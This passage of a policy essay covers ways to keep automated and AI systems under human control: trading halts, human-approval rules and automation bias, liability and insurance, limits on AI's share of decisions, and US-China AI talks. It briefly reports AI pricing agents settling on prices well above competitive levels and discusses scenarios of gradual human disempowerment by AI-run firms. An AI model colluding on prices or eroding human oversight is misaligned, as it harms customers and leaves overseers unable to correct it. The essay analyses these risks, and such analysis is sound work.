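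There is a precedent for placing evaluators inside companies, since bank supervisors have long worked inside large American banks. But those supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. Evaluators who rely on a company's promise can lose their access if the company changes its mind, and after months among the same colleagues they may become reluctant to criticise them. A contract could reduce both problems by fixing the evaluators' term in advance, moving them between companies and guaranteeing that they may publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

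## Limits on automation, liability and agreements between states

Records and audits can show that an automated system is doing harm, but somebody must be able to stop it, overrule it or make its owner pay. Stock exchanges have a lot of experience stopping automated systems, because after the 2010 crash they adopted rules that halt trading even if nobody yet knows the cause of the problem.

### Trading halts

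The first of these rules paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. From 2013 the exchanges replaced it with price bands. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent above and below the share's average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If sellers' lowest asking price stays at $95 for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The bands are better than the original pause because they block absurd trades. Under the 2010 rule, a share could still sell for a cent before trading paused.

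A separate rule stops the whole American stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, this rule stopped trading four times in eight trading days. A group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. However, the group was partly judging its own rule, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved on those days without it.

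The price bands worked less well on 24 August 2015, when they set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, by the SEC's count. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders value such a fund from the prices of the shares in it, so they couldn't value it properly while some of those shares weren't trading. Some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

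The main objection to halts is that they can cause the panic they are meant to prevent, because investors who expect one rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock market after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after 7 percent. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two points apart, compared with six in the United States, so when trading resumed after the first pause, investors had a reason to sell quickly.

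Trading halts can also go wrong because software runs them. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes the American price bands paused trading in dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, worth over $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185.10, and the exchange cancelled the trades.

Other automated markets could use halts if the rule that triggered them suited the problem. The two online shops that kept raising each other's prices by about 1 percent an hour would have charged 26 percent more after a day. A marketplace that froze automatic price changes whenever a price stood 20 percent above its level a day earlier would have stopped the spiral after 19 rounds. But the same rule would not affect Fish and colleagues' pricing agents, because it detects only rapid increases, and their prices settled well above the competitive level and stayed there.

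A halt also works only if somebody controls the place where the trading happens. An exchange can stop every order at once, but nobody can do that to agents buying from one another across the open internet. Stopping must also be safer than carrying on, which is usually true of share trading but may not be true of a hospital's supplies. A limit on volume may suit such systems better. For example, a welfare agency with a new automated system could send 1,000 debt notices and wait for the appeals before sending more.

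### Human approval

Where a halt would be too blunt, the law can require a person to oversee individual decisions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. When a system identifies somebody at a distance, for instance from their face, two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU has postponed these duties along with the Act's logging rules.

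It is doubtful that people can do this job. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists got about 80 percent of the images right when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced got 82 percent and 46 percent right. Experience helped a great deal, which makes the erosion of expertise that Catalini and colleagues predict more worrying.

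*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a computer-generated risk score for each case. A technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even though overruling the system could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had access to information that wasn't in the score.

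The time people have to review each decision probably matters as much as what they know, but Article 14 sets no minimum. An official who reviews 35 decisions in a seven-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the agency automates more of the work and sends her 420 decisions a day, she has one minute for each.

Adding a person can also make ordinary decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As AI improves, companies will therefore find it easier to argue that human approval only adds mistakes. They may be right about the average case, but approval is also meant to guard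 against rare disasters and to make somebody accountable for the decision.

The main objection to human oversight requirements comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms. He examined 41 policies with such requirements and concluded that people mostly can't oversee the algorithms as required, so the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift blame to the employees who approve the systems' decisions. Green wants agencies to show, before they use a system, that their form of oversight works.

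Airports already test whether screeners notice weapons by having X-ray machines sometimes add a fake image of one to the scan of a real bag. A lender could similarly slip a few wrong recommendations into each reviewer's queue and publish how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the lender should have to give them more time or fewer cases, or stop claiming that a human makes the decision.

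### Liability and insurance

Catalini and colleagues think trying to slow automation is futile, and would rather make firms pay for the harm it does. Suppose a firm saves $10 by skipping a check, but this imposes an expected loss of $30 on other people. The firm would do the check if it had to pay for the whole loss.

In practice it may not expect to pay the full 30. Suppose the expected loss comes from a 1 percent chance of causing 3,000 in damage.

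| Situation | What the firm expects to pay if it skips the check | Does it spend 10 on checking? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | No |
| Full liability | 30 | Yes |
| Victims can trace the harm to the firm one time in four | 7.5 | No |
| The firm has only 500 to pay with | 5 | No |

Courts could deal with harm that is hard to trace by making the firm pay four times the damage when someone does trace it, which would bring the expected payment back to 30. But this makes the last problem worse, because a firm that can't pay 3,000 can't pay 12,000 either.

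Compulsory insurance is the usual answer for firms that can't pay. The insurer covers the 3,000, and if it can tell which firms do their checks, it charges the others about 30 more, so checking saves a firm money. Catalini and colleagues propose that anyone running commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy should have to provide a financial guarantee in proportion to the scale and possible harm. Regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and auditable logs, because insurers can't set a price without them.

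Texas provides some evidence that this can work. In 2001 the state began requiring oil and gas producers to provide a financial guarantee, so that they could no longer avoid paying for pollution by going bankrupt. The economist Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that small firms then produced much less and polluted less, and that most of their production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. But an abandoned oil well is much easier to find than a bad automated decision, and regulators know who drilled it.

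Insurance also depends on customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 firms each pay a premium of 30, the insurer collects 30,000. In a typical year, ten of them each cause 3,000 in damage, and the premiums just cover it. But if all 1,000 firms use the same AI model and one fault affects them all, the claims come to 3 million, a hundred times the premiums. Catalini and colleagues concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of very advanced AI. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance up to a fixed sum, and after a larger accident all the operators share the cost, up to a limit.

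Some harms have no obvious defendant. Customers who overpay because several pricing agents have learned to avoid a price war may never find out. If a profession gradually loses the ability to check its own work, nobody can say which firm's hiring decision was responsible.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes too far for most cases in arguing that autonomous AI is moving beyond the reach of the law altogether, since it isn't a legal person and a sanction means nothing to an algorithm. A court doesn't have to punish the agent if it can fine the company that runs it. The keeper of a tiger is liable when it mauls somebody, whatever the keeper intended, and the law could treat the owner of an AI agent the same way.

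Veitch's argument is stronger for agents that run on a blockchain and control their own money, because there may be no company to sue. This complicates the proposal by Catalini and colleagues that AI agents pay one another over blockchains anyone can join without permission. Even if such a system recorded every payment perfectly, a victim could have nobody to claim compensation from.

### Keeping people in the decisions

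Liability doesn't help when people lose influence without suffering a loss that a court could put a price on. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the loss of influence directly. In the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. In politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws have become and how large a role AI has in writing policy, in legal processes and in the security services.

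The proportion of decisions that AI makes would be easy to fake. Suppose an AI system recommends 10,000 loan decisions and a bank's staff change three of them before approving the rest. The bank's records would show that people made all 10,000. Counting how often staff change the result would be more informative, although a low number might also mean that the system is good. The bank could learn more from a drill in which staff handle a day's applications without the system. If they can't, the bank can no longer take the work back from the system.

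Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, barring AI from acting alone in some fields, restricting its ownership of assets, and taxing the revenue it generates to pay for human participation. They also want AI systems, or what they produce, to be understandable enough for people to handle legal and scientific matters themselves.

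A limit on AI's share of decisions would need careful drafting. For example, a lender might make 950 loans of $1,000 and 50 loans of $1 million, under a rule that AI may decide at most 80 percent of them. The lender could have its staff decide 200 of the small loans and leave the rest to AI. AI would then decide 80 percent of the loans and 99.6 percent of the money lent.

Nobody has tried such limits on AI across an economy, but some older rules protect human jobs from machines. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1949, and its ban outlasted every other state's. The ban survived competition because drivers in New Jersey can't easily buy petrol from a company abroad. But keeping people in a job doesn't necessarily give them influence, since pump attendants have no more say over the oil industry than drivers do.

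Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. Limits are also much less effective if only some countries adopt them, and the strongest economies could then be those whose people have the least influence.

### Two countries and one set of rules

In version 1c of the scenario in Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies of the production web, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. A government might do this even if it wants every country to keep the rules.

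Suppose two countries each start with 10 points of wellbeing. When one country loosens its rules, it gains 5 from new business, and the other loses 4 as its companies leave. The looser rules also make an accident more likely, which lowers each country's wellbeing by 3. If only country A loosens its rules, it ends up with 10 + 5 − 3 = 12, and country B with 10 − 4 − 3 = 3. Each cell of the table gives A's result first.

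| | B keeps its rules | B loosens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its rules** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A loosens its rules** | 12, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 points by loosening its rules, and the same is true of B. So both loosen them and end up with 5 instead of 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Catalini and colleagues describe the AI race between countries in the same terms. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country does as little as it can. But the formula doesn't always produce a dilemma in which racing leaves both countries worse off. Suppose both have a capability of 10 and the multiple is 0.5, which gives each a security of 5. If both race to a capability of 12, each has a security of 6, so both are better off by this measure. Racing hurts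 both only if the multiple is above 1, or if one also counts the danger from unsafe AI, which the formula leaves out.

Governments' beliefs about that danger can decide the outcome. If each government in the table expected to lose 6 points instead of 3 from loosening its own rules, it would expect to end up 1 point worse off and would keep its current rules without any agreement. A government that thinks the winner of the race takes everything will put the gain from racing far above 5. President Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.

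Governments can also change the payoffs. Catalini and colleagues want democracies to form a coalition that admits foreign AI services only if they meet verifiable safety standards. Suppose B loses 3 points if it is shut out of A's market. If B loosens its rules while A keeps its own, B now gets 9 instead of 12, so it does better to keep its rules too. But if both countries have already loosened their rules, neither gains by restoring them alone, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 3. A coalition is therefore much easier to maintain than to start once countries have loosened their rules.

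This approach has worked for other products. Car makers accepted California's strict exhaust limits because they wanted to sell cars there. Rules about what companies may sell to a country's residents are harder to escape than rules about where companies may set up, which fail in Critch's story. But the approach depends on companies needing human customers. Once production web companies sell mainly to one another, losing access to a country's shoppers hardly matters to them.

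Two existing AI blocs don't make access to their members' markets depend on safety. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 26 signatories, tries to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members and promotes what it calls inclusive governance. The Standard's editorial *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* points out that Pax Silica's declaration isn't binding and that Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

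### Agreeing to go more slowly

If competition between companies and countries is the problem, they could try to slow down together. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* raised the question of how fast AI development should go, and Amodei took it up in his September essay. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that AI companies coordinate the pace of progress and governments cooperate worldwide.

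A letter and an essay are not binding. The firmest commitments that followed, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were to let in evaluators, which does not limit how fast either company develops its models. Coordinating the pace of development would be harder, because an agreement between rivals to hold back a product can raise problems under competition law. The companies would probably need a government's permission. They would also need a way to detect cheating, which evaluators inside each company might help with.

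Slowing the development of frontier AI would only partly address the loss of oversight across the economy. Even if every AI company stopped training new models, banks and welfare agencies would keep automating with the models they already have. But regulators, courts and professions would have more time to adapt.

The talks between the United States and China have gone further than those between any other governments. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits". On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to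 The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, and that the meeting came days after new American restrictions on China's access to chips. The details of the incident channel had not been settled at the time, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

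The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The governments also haven't settled which operations it covers or how involved a person must be.

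That last point matters because "involved" could mean very little. A commander with thirty seconds to confirm a target is less able to catch a mistake than the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

As of December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk, but not to slow down or to follow any rule that the other could check. An incident channel could still stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, and news of a serious accident abroad might persuade a government that the danger is greater than it thought. But a gradual loss of understanding may never produce an incident to report.

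American politics makes stricter agreements unlikely for now. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning against handing society over to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but one member's support is far from enough to pass a law.

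### The case against restraint

Delaying AI would be expensive if it is as useful as its supporters expect. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, holding back 1 percent of output for a year costs $300 billion. Some of that output would be medicines, so people could die waiting for them. The delay would still be worth it if it removed a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing more than $30 trillion. But nobody can measure such chances well enough to settle whether a delay is worth it, and a government that always assumed the worst would never allow anything new.

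This objection applies less to the milder measures. A five-minute trading pause costs very little, and a firm that pays for the damage it causes can still automate wherever the benefits exceed the harm. Liability does slow automation somewhat because it makes some unchecked uses unprofitable, although Catalini and colleagues present it as an alternative to slowing down.

Restraint can also protect the companies that are already ahead. In Texas, the financial guarantee moved production to larger firms. Catalini and colleagues expect the best human checkers to gather in a few companies rich enough to insure AI's work, leaving everyone else with unchecked automation. An agreement on pace could also favor the leading AI companies by keeping rivals from overtaking them. Amodei and Altman therefore have an interest in the subject, although that doesn't show they are wrong. A government could reduce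 the problem by setting the limits itself and applying them only to the largest systems.

The most serious objection to these rules is that they would give power to governments that may not deserve it. Ministers kept Robodebt, a government scheme, going through years of criticism. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state with AI-run security services could stop protests before they start. Veitch points out that many governments buy surveillance tools from the same companies they regulate, and are reluctant to disclose how they use the tools. A government could also grant AI licences as favours to friendly companies or withhold them from a newspaper.

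These are good reasons to apply the rules to governments first. A law could require human officials for arrests, evictions and benefit cuts, partly because an official can refuse an order and talk to a journalist. It could also let people sue the state for automated mistakes on the same terms as they would sue a company. And it could let a court suspend a scheme while a test case is under way, which the tribunals that heard Robodebt appeals couldn't do.

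International agreements need similar protection. Citizens can hold their government to a treaty that a legislature has debated and published. The understanding on military AI is recorded only in officials' statements, so if either country broke it, its citizens would have no text to cite.
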